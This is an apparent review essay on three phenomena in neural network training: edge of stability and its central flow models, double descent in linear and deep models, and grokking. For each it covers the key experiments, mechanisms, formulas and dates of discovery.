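Suppose $y$ starts at 6 and $x$ is close to zero. The slope raises $y$ by about 0.003 per step, so the curvature $y$ reaches the limit of 6.67 after about 220 steps. At $y = 6.8$ the multiplier on $x$ is −1.04, so the swings in $x$ grow by about 4% per step. $y$ keeps rising until $0.15x^2$ exceeds 0.003, when $x$ is more than 0.14 from zero. If the swings reach 0.3, $y$ falls by 0.0105 per step, more than three times as fast as it rose. Once $y$ is below the limit, the swings shrink and $y$ can rise again. In Berthier's simulation these fluctuations die away and $y$ settles at the limit.

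The example has three timescales. The sign of $x$ flips at every step, the stabilization cycle takes a time proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and the drift along the valley takes a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller makes the cycle 10 times longer and the drift 100 times slower. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the timescales move further apart, the fluctuations become smaller, and the path converges to the central flow. The first correction to that limit gives the equations of Damian's group.

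Berthier's derivation is not rigorous, because he matches terms of the same order in $\varepsilon$ without bounding the remainder. He describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. He also has to assume that the limiting path stays within the stable region, and he gives an example where it doesn't. In that example, $h$ lacks the $-x$ term, so nothing disturbs $x$ on the valley floor, and $x$ becomes exponentially small before $y$ reaches the limit. The swings then take so long to grow that $y$ climbs far past the limit, and the push that follows is strong enough to make the run diverge. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some small disturbance, which could be noise or rounding error.

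The analysis also explains why, in real networks, fluctuations in sharpness tend to fade when one eigenvalue is at the limit but persist once a second reaches it. With two or more at the limit, there is generally no steady oscillation that balances the rise in every direction, so the oscillations must keep changing.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, connected several of these models. Their own earlier rod flow treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. The edge coupling, which Litman introduced in 2026, is a function of two positions $w$ and $w'$:

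$$A(w,w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w'\|^2$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w' = w - \eta\nabla L(w)$, which is one step of gradient descent. Setting the other derivative to zero gives the step back from $w'$ to $w$. Both derivatives are zero only when gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. Regis and Chewi derived both rod flow and the central flow from this function. Rod flow averages over the flips in sign, and the central flow also averages over the stabilization cycle, so it describes the same motion in less detail. Regis and Chewi also corrected an error in rod flow that had affected its behavior when the sharpness first reaches the limit, and extended both models to Adam, which has its own stability threshold.

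### What remains unexplained

None of these models explains why the sharpness rises. Damian's group assumed that it does, and the central flow paper says that progressive sharpening "remains theoretically unexplained". According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have proved that it occurs in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers, but nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks. There are some clues. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. There is none in the infinitely wide lazy limit, because the Hessian barely changes during training.

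Training with small batches, the usual practice, is also poorly understood. Under SGD the sharpness doesn't always settle, and no formula predicts its level from the learning rate and batch size. The 2021 paper found a possible counterpart to the edge of stability, a state in which SGD's updates sometimes raise the loss on average, although smaller steps or larger batches would consistently lower it. In 2024, Andreyev and Beneventano described an "edge of stochastic stability" for SGD. There is still no central flow for SGD. Existing analyses of its average path hold only in limiting cases, such as a vanishing learning rate, and only when the loss is already near zero.

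The effect on generalization is also unclear. In one standard setting, Damian's group found that full-batch gradient descent generalized better at larger learning rates, which keep the sharpness lower, but researchers disagree about whether the lower sharpness is the reason. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied which examples a network learns at the edge. They trained a network to tell automobiles from trucks and split each run into two copies when the sharpness reached the limit. They kept the learning rate at 0.01 in one copy and halved it in the other, which doubled the limit and moved training away from the edge for a while.

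The copy at the edge made faster progress on mislabeled pictures and on pictures altered to be far from their class average. It made slower progress on typical pictures and on those near the boundary between classes. The pattern held for other architectures and optimizers but weakened as the number of classes grew. Kwag and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that this pattern changes how well a network generalizes.

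### Dates

- First sighting: 2018, when Xing and colleagues saw the bouncing and Wu and colleagues found solutions with a sharpness near $2/\eta$.
- Recognition: March 2021, with the full-batch experiments of Cohen and colleagues.
- Tested mechanism: September 2022, a lag of 1.5 years, with the proof of self-stabilization. Proofs for special cases appeared earlier that year.
- Predictive account: October 2024, a lag of about 3.6 years, with the central flow. The 2022 equations already gave correct numbers for some real networks, but only while a single eigenvalue was at the limit.
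- Settled: open, with a lag of more than 5.7 years by December 2026. The explanations of why the sharpness stops at $2/\eta$ now largely fit together, but there is no accepted explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

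## Double descent

The second case is double descent, an exception to the textbook U-shaped curve of test error against model size. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

### The curve in small and large models

Belkin and colleagues named the curve in 2018. Their clearest example was a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights keep their random starting values, so that training sets only the output weights. This amounts to linear regression on random features. They fitted it to 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With 10,000 features, the model fitted every training digit but was useless at classifying new ones. With many more features, it classified new digits better than the best small model.

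Above 10,000 features, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data. The experimenters chose the one with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Like the test error, this norm peaked at the threshold and then fell. In a smaller illustration, they fitted curves through ten points. Increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm from about 695 to about 159 and made the curve look smoother. They argued that a larger model can pass through the data in more ways, some of them smoother, and that choosing the smallest norm picks out a smooth one.

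They found the same shape in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in ordinary networks with one hidden layer. When trained on 4,000 images of digits in ten classes, the network reached the threshold at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden neurons.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) extended the result to deep networks in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, with different widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), after giving 15% of the training pictures a random wrong label. Test error peaked among the narrower networks, then fell again up to the standard width. More label noise made the peak taller and moved it to larger networks, since wrong labels are harder to fit. Without label noise, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10, but it still peaked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in transformers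 trained to translate.

The peak also appears when model size is fixed. Over a long training run, a large network's test error can fall, rise as the network comes close to fitting all its data, and fall again. Adding data can also worsen test performance by moving the threshold, since a larger dataset takes a larger model to fit. A transformer well past the threshold with 4,000 German–English sentence pairs could be close to it with 18,000, and at some model sizes the larger dataset gave a higher test loss.

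To cover all three versions, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with close to zero error. Increasing width or training time raises it. They conjectured that more complexity can raise or lower test error when this number is close to the number of training examples, and that otherwise it lowers test error. The conjecture is informal, since they had no principled definition of "close". They called the mechanism behind double descent in deep networks an important open question.

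### Earlier sightings

Belkin's group suggested that statisticians had overlooked the second descent because they mostly worked with small, fixed sets of features or used regularization, which flattens the peak. Loog, Viering and colleagues replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) that people had seen it long before. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments on artificial data, using the same minimum-norm solution. They varied the number of examples rather than features, but physicists who studied learning often plotted error against the ratio of the two, which puts both kinds of experiment on one graph.

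In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain very large models, performance improves as soon as this ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000 Duin published curves for real data that look much like Belkin's. Loog and colleagues grant that the 2018 paper went significantly further, with results for neural networks and random forests. The early results also showed that the peak depends on the method. Support vector machines, which look for the widest margin between two classes, improved steadily with no peak.

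### Why linear regression has a peak

Suppose each of $n$ training examples has $p$ features, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call such data isotropic, because it varies equally in every direction. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the squares of the true weights add up to $r^2$. The risk is the average squared gap between the model's prediction for a new input and the noiseless answer. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, showed that when $n$ and $p$ are large, the risk of the minimum-norm solution depends on the ratio $\gamma = p/n$:

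$$R = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

The terms with $\sigma^2$ are the variance, which is the error that comes from fitting noise. The term with $r^2$ is the bias, the error that would remain if one averaged over many draws of the noise. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$:

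| Features per example, γ | Variance | Bias | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Near the threshold, the fitted model's risk is about twice the risk of 5 that comes from always predicting zero. In the same setup, adding data can also raise the risk, an effect that *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studied in detail. With 1,000 features, going from 500 to 909 examples lowers $\gamma$ from 2 to 1.1 and raises the risk from 3.5 to 10.5.

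Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, had already explained the explosion in test error at 1. Here $\lambda$ is the sum of squares of the training inputs along some direction. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the training inputs barely vary in that direction, and the model needs a weight of about 10 to fit label noise of size 1. A new input may well have a value of 1 in that direction, which would put the prediction off by 10. In general, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ contributes $\sigma^2/\lambda$ to the expected squared error.

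When there are far more examples than features, the training data varies appreciably in every direction. When the two numbers are equal, many directions have a small but nonzero $\lambda$, and these cause the peak in test error. When there are more features than examples, some directions have a $\lambda$ of exactly zero. Gradient descent never moves the weights along them, so they add no noise, and in the remaining directions $\lambda$ is well above zero again.

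This also explains why early stopping helps. After training for a time $t$, in suitable units, the noise in a direction contributes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2$$

For $\lambda = 0.01$, the error from noise eventually reaches $100\sigma^2$, but at $t = 10$ it is only $0.9\sigma^2$. By then, training has finished fitting a direction with $\lambda = 1$. Stopping at that point keeps the signal learned along the strong direction and avoids almost all of the error from noise in the weak one.

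In the isotropic model, the second descent never brings the risk as low as it was at $\gamma = 0.5$. The risk reaches a minimum of about 3.5 near $\gamma = 1.8$ and then rises back toward 5. Hastie and colleagues got a curve more like a neural network's by assuming that the features are many noisy measurements of a few underlying variables. Each new feature then adds information about those variables, so the risk can keep falling however large the model gets.

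The lag depends heavily on the starting date. Advani and Saxe published their explanation for linear models 28 years after Vallet's experiments, but 14 months before Belkin's paper made the curve famous. If Opper's proof counts as an explanation, the lag from the first observation is about a year. For deep networks, the lag arguably starts with the ResNet experiments of December 2019, and the curve is still unexplained after seven years.

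### Benign overfitting

The formula explains why the error falls past the peak, but in the isotropic case, fitting noisy labels exactly still adds substantial error. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a model can fit every noisy label and still predict almost as well as possible, which they call benign overfitting.

It requires a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot, which carry the signal, and very many in which they vary only slightly. The model fits the label noise with small weights spread over the weak directions. A new input has only small values in those directions, so these weights hardly affect the prediction.

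Let $v_i$ be the variance of the inputs along direction $i$, in descending order. The theorem separates the first $k$ directions from the rest at the point where the total variance of the rest is at least a constant times $n$ times the largest of them. Apart from constants, the noise then adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right), \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} v_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} v_i^2}$$

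$R_k$ is an effective count of the weak directions, and equals the actual count if they all have the same variance. With 100 examples, 10 directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.001, the noise adds about $0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11$ times $\sigma^2$. With only 200 weak directions it would add about 0.6 times $\sigma^2$. Overparameterization is essential here because the weak directions must far outnumber the examples.

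Overfitting is benign only under fairly demanding conditions. If the variances form one fixed infinite sequence, they must shrink at almost exactly the slowest rate that keeps their sum finite. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) adds that in regression, overfitting is generally not benign unless the labels are a linear function of the important features plus noise. How much of this applies to large networks is part of the wider question of why they generalize.

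### Tuned regularization

Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\kappa$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, much like weight decay. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that with isotropic data and the best choice of $\kappa$, which is $p\sigma^2/r^2$, the peak disappears. The risk becomes the average of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_i + \kappa}$$

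where $\lambda_i$ is again the sum of squares of the training inputs along direction $i$. In their example, with 500 features, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the best $\kappa$ is 125. A direction with a $\lambda$ of 0.01 then contributes about $0.008\sigma^2$ instead of $100\sigma^2$. Another training example can raise the $\lambda_i$ but never lower them, so more data never hurts. A separate theorem shows that larger models never do worse, in a setting where a model of size $d$ sees the inputs through $d$ random projections.

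They also found that a tuned penalty could remove the peak in convolutional networks. But they constructed a data distribution on which more data worsens test performance even with the best ridge penalty. The penalty also has to be well chosen. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and found that test error can show a double descent as the penalty's strength varies.

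### The dispute over parameter counts

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the curve looks strange only because its horizontal axis combines two ways of adding parameters. In Belkin's experiment with decision trees, the experimenters first add leaves to a single tree. A tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so they then average more trees. Error follows an ordinary U or L shape as either the number of leaves or the number of trees increases separately. The second descent begins where the experimenters switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

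They also found a hidden switch in linear regression. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure that first uses all the features to construct $n$ summary features, without using the labels, and then fits one weight for each. Extra features improve the summary features but don't increase the number of fitted weights.

They therefore replaced the raw count with an effective number of parameters, which measures how a model combines the training labels when it predicts for new inputs. This number doesn't rise past the threshold, and when error is plotted against it, the double descent curves in their experiments fold back into a rough U shape. They also argue that classical statisticians wouldn't have seen a second descent because they often measured error on the training inputs with fresh noise in the labels. All models that fit the training data exactly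 make the same predictions on those inputs, so making such a model larger can't reduce this error.

The argument is convincing for the methods studied, which did not include deep networks. In deep networks, varying a single experimental setting such as width can produce the whole curve. The 2019 definition of effective model complexity also did not rely on counting parameters, and the peak still occurs where that complexity matches the number of training examples. A new complexity axis also doesn't help an engineer much if it can be computed only from a trained model, because the engineer has to choose the width before training and may still choose one at the peak.

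The two camps disagree more about whether the U-shaped curve was ever wrong than about the mechanism. Belkin's group says that larger models find smoother fits, and Curth's group says that larger models use no more effective parameters. Both statements are true for minimum-norm regression. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues similarly that, during the second descent, larger neural networks reach about the same training error but can be more compressible, and so simpler in that sense. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) tried another measure in place of model size, plotting the test loss of ResNet18s with widths from 1 to 128 against a measure of how steeply a network's output changes around its training examples.

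### Deep networks and language models

Several experiments suggest that the linear mechanism, or something like it, operates in deep networks. Label noise makes the peak taller. Averaging several networks, which reduces variance, helps most near the threshold. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that the peak during a ResNet18's training disappears when the small principal components of the data, the directions in which the data varies least, are removed. The peak also appears only above a minimum level of noise.

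Nobody has turned this into a formula for deep networks. Hastie and colleagues' link between their model and real networks holds only in the lazy regime, and *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise notes that the linear formula leaves out feature learning. The location of the peak is also uncertain. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) concludes that deep learning models do not always have a peak at the interpolation threshold.

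Work continued through 2026. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes theories for linear models in which the second fall during training occurs because the model learns some features faster than others. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes one explanation for both this fall and grokking. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) bounds the test loss using ideas from data compression, but it gives no tight formula for deep networks. It also finds that no earlier information-theoretic framework explains double descent in full generality.

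Double descent has had little visible effect on large language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how these models improve with size, or in similar studies of vision transformers. They suggest that ordinary regularization, including early stopping, may be the reason. Another likely reason is that these models aren't overparameterized, so they never reach the threshold. The translation transformers that did show a peak were trained for a long time on small datasets.

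### Dates

- First sighting: 1989, with the experiments of Vallet and colleagues on artificial data.
- Recognition: December 2018, when Belkin and colleagues named the curve, 29 years after the first sighting.
- Tested mechanism: October 2017, 1.2 years before recognition, when Advani and Saxe traced the peak in linear models to near-zero eigenvalues and found similar behavior in simulations of nonlinear networks. Opper and colleagues had proved in 1990 that the peak exists in certain models.
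- Predictive account: open, with a lag of almost 8 years by December 2026. The exact formulas cover linear models and networks with fixed random features.
- Settled: open, also with a lag of almost 8 years. The linear case is well understood, but no agreed account covers deep networks, and researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's complexity.

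## Grokking

The third case is grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. A network gets every training example right, but its accuracy on new examples stays close to chance for thousands more steps before climbing to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues first presented the effect at a workshop in 2021 and named it in *Grokking* (2022).

### The original experiments

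Power and colleagues trained small transformers to complete tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, where $a/b$ is the number $c$ from 0 to 96 for which $b \times c$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by 97. For example, $3/2$ is 50, because $2 \times 50 = 100$, which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 97. The transformers received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they could learn how the numbers relate to one another only from the equations they were trained on.

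The full table has 9,312 equations, and the network trained on a random half of them. Training accuracy was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. This run used Adam without weight decay, which later became a problem for several explanations.

The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. Another table listed the results of combining rearrangements of five objects. When the training set contained 25 to 30% of this table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%, even though the network tended to fit the smaller training set sooner. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. Weight decay helped more than any other change to the training recipe, and it more than halved the data needed compared with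 most of the other changes.

Others had seen late generalization before. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) traces it to 2020 work by Blanc and colleagues on simplified shallow networks and on matrix sensing, which is recovering a matrix from a limited set of measurements.

### Random search and structured representations

In January 2022 Beren Millidge suggested that training wanders at random among the solutions that fit the data until it happens on one that generalizes. If so, some starting weights should be lucky, and training many copies at once should find a good solution sooner. Barak and colleagues looked for both effects in small networks trained to tell whether a few hidden positions in a string of bits held an odd or even number of ones. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reports that Barak's team found neither effect. The team did find a hidden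 quantity that kept improving while test accuracy seemed stuck.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, attributed generalization to the way the network represents its inputs. Their toy model learned ordinary addition. It represented each number as a list of trainable values, called an embedding, added the embeddings of the two inputs, and passed the sum to a small network that output the answer. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8, a model that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also get 5 + 9 right without having seen it.

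When two training sums have the same answer, training pushes the embeddings of the numbers in each sum to add up to the same total. With enough such pairs, the only arrangement left is a row of evenly spaced points. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that a random training set would force this arrangement once it covered about 40% of the addition table. In trained models, the time to reach the arrangement also changed sharply at about 40%.

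This is good evidence about why a minimum amount of data is necessary, but it explains less about the delay. The theory predicts that more data shortens the delay, but it matched the measured step counts only in their general trend. The experimenters could also remove the delay by adjusting learning rates and weight decay. Bertolotti and Cazzola raise another problem, citing Pearce and colleagues, who found networks with well-organized embeddings that did not generalize.

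### Slingshots

In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues studied modular division without weight decay and attributed grokking to the optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a small constant, $\varepsilon$. After a network has fitted its data, the gradients are tiny, and dividing by them keeps the steps large. On a quadratic loss, a simplified version of Adam is guaranteed to converge if the curvature is below $2\varepsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, this threshold is 0.00002, whereas the limit for gradient descent at the same learning rate is 2,000.

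In their runs, the last layer's weights alternated between growing fast and leveling off. At each switch the training loss spiked, the internal features changed quickly, and test accuracy often jumped. They called the cycle a slingshot. Larger values of $\varepsilon$ produced fewer slingshots and later grokking. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ the network had no slingshots and had still not generalized after 500,000 steps.

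That experiment can't separate the effect of the slingshots from the other effects of $\varepsilon$ late in training. Slingshots also can't explain every case of grokking, because Thilak's group never saw them with SGD, and Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues later produced grokking with plain gradient descent in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023).

### The size of the weights

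Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that solutions which generalize have weights of a certain overall size, or norm. A network that starts with larger weights can fit its training data without going anywhere near that size. Training then has almost no gradient left to follow, and only weight decay continues to shrink the weights. If the norm starts at $w_0$ and has to reach $w_c$, the number of steps is about

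$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay.

They tested this by training one small network to imitate another, starting with weights twice the standard size. The time to 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, but the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. When the weights started at half the standard size, the network generalized quickly at every setting. On an arithmetic task, they almost eliminated grokking by holding the weight norm at a small fixed value throughout training.

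Experiments that changed the starting weights and the weight decay support this mechanism for the networks in question, but it doesn't cover every case. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm was rising. Golechha observed grokking with a regularization term that rewarded large weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

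### The algorithm inside the network

In the next study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what a network has learned by the time it generalizes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, then worked out its algorithm from its weights.

The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past 113 simply means going round again. A number $a$ gets the angle $2\pi k a/113$ for some whole number $k$, called a frequency. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines them using identities such as

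$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score made up of terms of the form $\cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\big)$, which equals 1 when $c$ is correct.

One frequency would not separate the right answer from all the wrong ones. At $k=14$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

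Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the other components were only adding noise.

Nanda's group used this knowledge to study how the network changed during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change smoothly before its behavior does. Restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the error on the training data when those frequencies are removed, and it rises when the network stops relying on memorized answers.

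The two measures divided the run into three phases:

1. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorized its training data and made no use of the five frequencies.
2. From 1,400 to 9,400, the circle algorithm formed. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
3. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution, and the test loss dropped suddenly.

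The standstill was therefore a period of steady progress, at least in this network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. But the measures depend on knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda's group could not predict when the test loss would drop. They also attributed the later phases to weight decay, since their networks did not grok without some form of regularization. This explanation doesn't fit the original division run, which grokked without regularization.

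### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) explains why weight decay should favor the general algorithm. It treats the network as containing two mechanisms, or circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. A circuit is efficient if it can give the correct answer a high score using small weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training gradually shifts weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and generalizes later, which is grokking.

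Efficiency depends on the amount of data. A general algorithm can handle new examples without a larger weight norm, but a memorizing circuit has to store each one. Suppose the algorithm needs a norm of 30 for any number of examples, while memorizing needs a norm of 10 for 500 examples, plus 1 for every 50 after that. The two are equally efficient at 1,500 examples. Below that, memorizing needs a smaller norm, so the network should not grok.

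This led them to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. One was ungrokking, in which a network that already generalizes goes back to memorizing when it continues training on too few examples. They trained networks on the whole addition table and then on small parts of it. When the part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell sharply to near zero. The critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay, as their theory predicted. Test accuracy also fell sharply on other tasks.

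In semi-grokking, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and test accuracy rises late and only partway. This was consistent with the theory but not strictly implied by it. Among 200 runs near the critical size, at least six finished in this state, including one with 83% test accuracy. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully.

Successful predictions of new effects are stronger evidence than a fit to known curves. Most of the runs also had no slingshots. But Varma's group said the biggest limitation of their account was its reliance on weight decay, and suggested that plain gradient descent has some similar effect that favors efficient circuits. They also could not explain why the general circuit develops slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as data shrinks.

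### From lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues proposed that a grokking network starts in the lazy regime, fits the training set with its random initial features, and only later learns features suited to the task.

The paper's main example was a two-layer network learning a quadratic function that depends on only one weighted sum of its $D$ inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn it, while a network that finds the right direction needs on the order of $D$. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constants. The network can then generalize from 1,000 examples, but only if its features change. With far more data, even a lazy network would generalize, and training and test loss would fall together.

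They controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant kept the network lazy for longer and lengthened the delay, while a small one removed it. Adjusting the constant also gradually eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda's group had studied, and controlled grokking on handwritten digits. The account explains the *Omnigrok* results as well, because large initial weights also make a network lazy.

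Later in 2023, Lyu and colleagues proved that networks trained with weight decay $\lambda$ can pass abruptly from lazy to rich behavior. The length of the lazy period is proportional to $\log\alpha/\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights. Xu and colleagues point out that the proof does not show that the network ends up generalizing, so it does not prove grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes the same two stages, a fast one toward the lazy solution and a slow one toward the rich solution.

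Bertolotti and Cazzola find little evidence against the idea that the lazy regime causes the delay. They object that it explains little about what makes the network generalize after it leaves that regime. Feature learning is a broad description that covers the circle algorithm and many other things.

### Rounding errors

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) investigates why many networks fail to grok without regularization. Its explanation involves the softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

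Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making all its scores larger, which widens the gaps between them without changing its predictions. Suppose the correct answer leads its only competitor by 17. The softmax adds $e^{-17}$, about 0.00000004, to 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic the result rounds to exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient for the correct score are both zero, and training stalls before the network has learned to generalize.

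They tried a version of the softmax that avoids the rounding, and an update rule that removes the part of each step that only scales up the scores. Bertolotti and Cazzola report in a survey that both greatly reduced the delay and that more precise arithmetic had a similar effect, though the survey attributes the work to a different group.

Weight decay therefore also helps by keeping the scores from growing until they cause rounding errors. These errors help explain why networks sometimes never generalize, but they can't be the origin of grokking in general, because the networks of Kumar's group grokked with a squared-error loss, which involves no softmax.

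### How far the explanations have converged

Bertolotti and Cazzola selected 45 papers from 241 candidates and sorted their explanations of grokking into eleven mechanisms. They consider the mechanisms "not mutually exclusive" and suggest that different ones act at different stages. For instance, a network might memorize because it starts in the lazy regime, then slowly leave the memorized solution because of weight decay.

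Some of the eleven candidate explanations overlap, so researchers disagree less than the count suggests. Bertolotti and Cazzola themselves treat well-organized embeddings as one form of low complexity, and weight norm is one way of measuring complexity. Slingshots can act as a kind of regularization. Random search is the only candidate that the survey's evidence contradicts outright. Researchers who favor the others mostly agree that the network quickly finds a solution that fits the training data but doesn't generalize, and that some weaker influence then slowly moves it to one that does.

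Eight of the papers in the survey found that networks can generalize late without weight decay, and three found it necessary. These results are compatible if other things can take the place of weight decay, but then grokking may have no single cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

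Researchers also don't agree on what the network does during the standstill, which *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) calls an open question. The paper proposes that the network is searching for the right subspace, a limited set of directions that contains the solution, and computes that subspace before training begins. Starting the network there, with nothing else changed, cut the median time to grok from 64,050 steps to 150. This shows that finding the right directions takes up nearly all of the delay in those networks, though the search could still involve the kind of steady progress that Nanda's group measured.

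### A proof for ridge regression

Xu and colleagues gave the first proof that covers the whole sequence of fitting the training data, generalizing poorly for a long time, and eventually generalizing well. The proof is for ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) with more weights than training examples, trained by gradient descent from random initial weights.

As in the overparameterized linear models of double descent, the training data constrain only some directions of the weight vector. Along the other directions, only weight decay moves the weights. After $t$ steps, the two parts have shrunk by factors of about

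$$\big(1-\eta s-\eta\lambda\big)^t \quad\text{and}\quad \big(1-\eta\lambda\big)^t$$

Here $s$ is the smallest nonzero curvature of the training loss, so the first factor describes the slowest of the constrained directions. The distance between these weights and their final values is the quantity that shrinks.

A toy linear model has two weights, both starting at 1, and the correct prediction is always 0. The single training example has the value 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so it constrains only the first weight. The first weight shrinks by 10% per step, while weight decay shrinks the second by 0.1%. After about 66 steps, the first weight has fallen a thousandfold and the squared error on the training example is about one millionth. The second weight is still 0.94, so a new input with the value 1 for the second feature gets a prediction of about 0.94. The second weight needs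 about 6,900 steps to fall a thousandfold.

Reducing weight decay to a tenth of its value increases the 6,900 steps to about 69,000 but barely changes the 66, because the first weight's speed comes almost entirely from the data. Weaker weight decay can therefore make the delay arbitrarily long.

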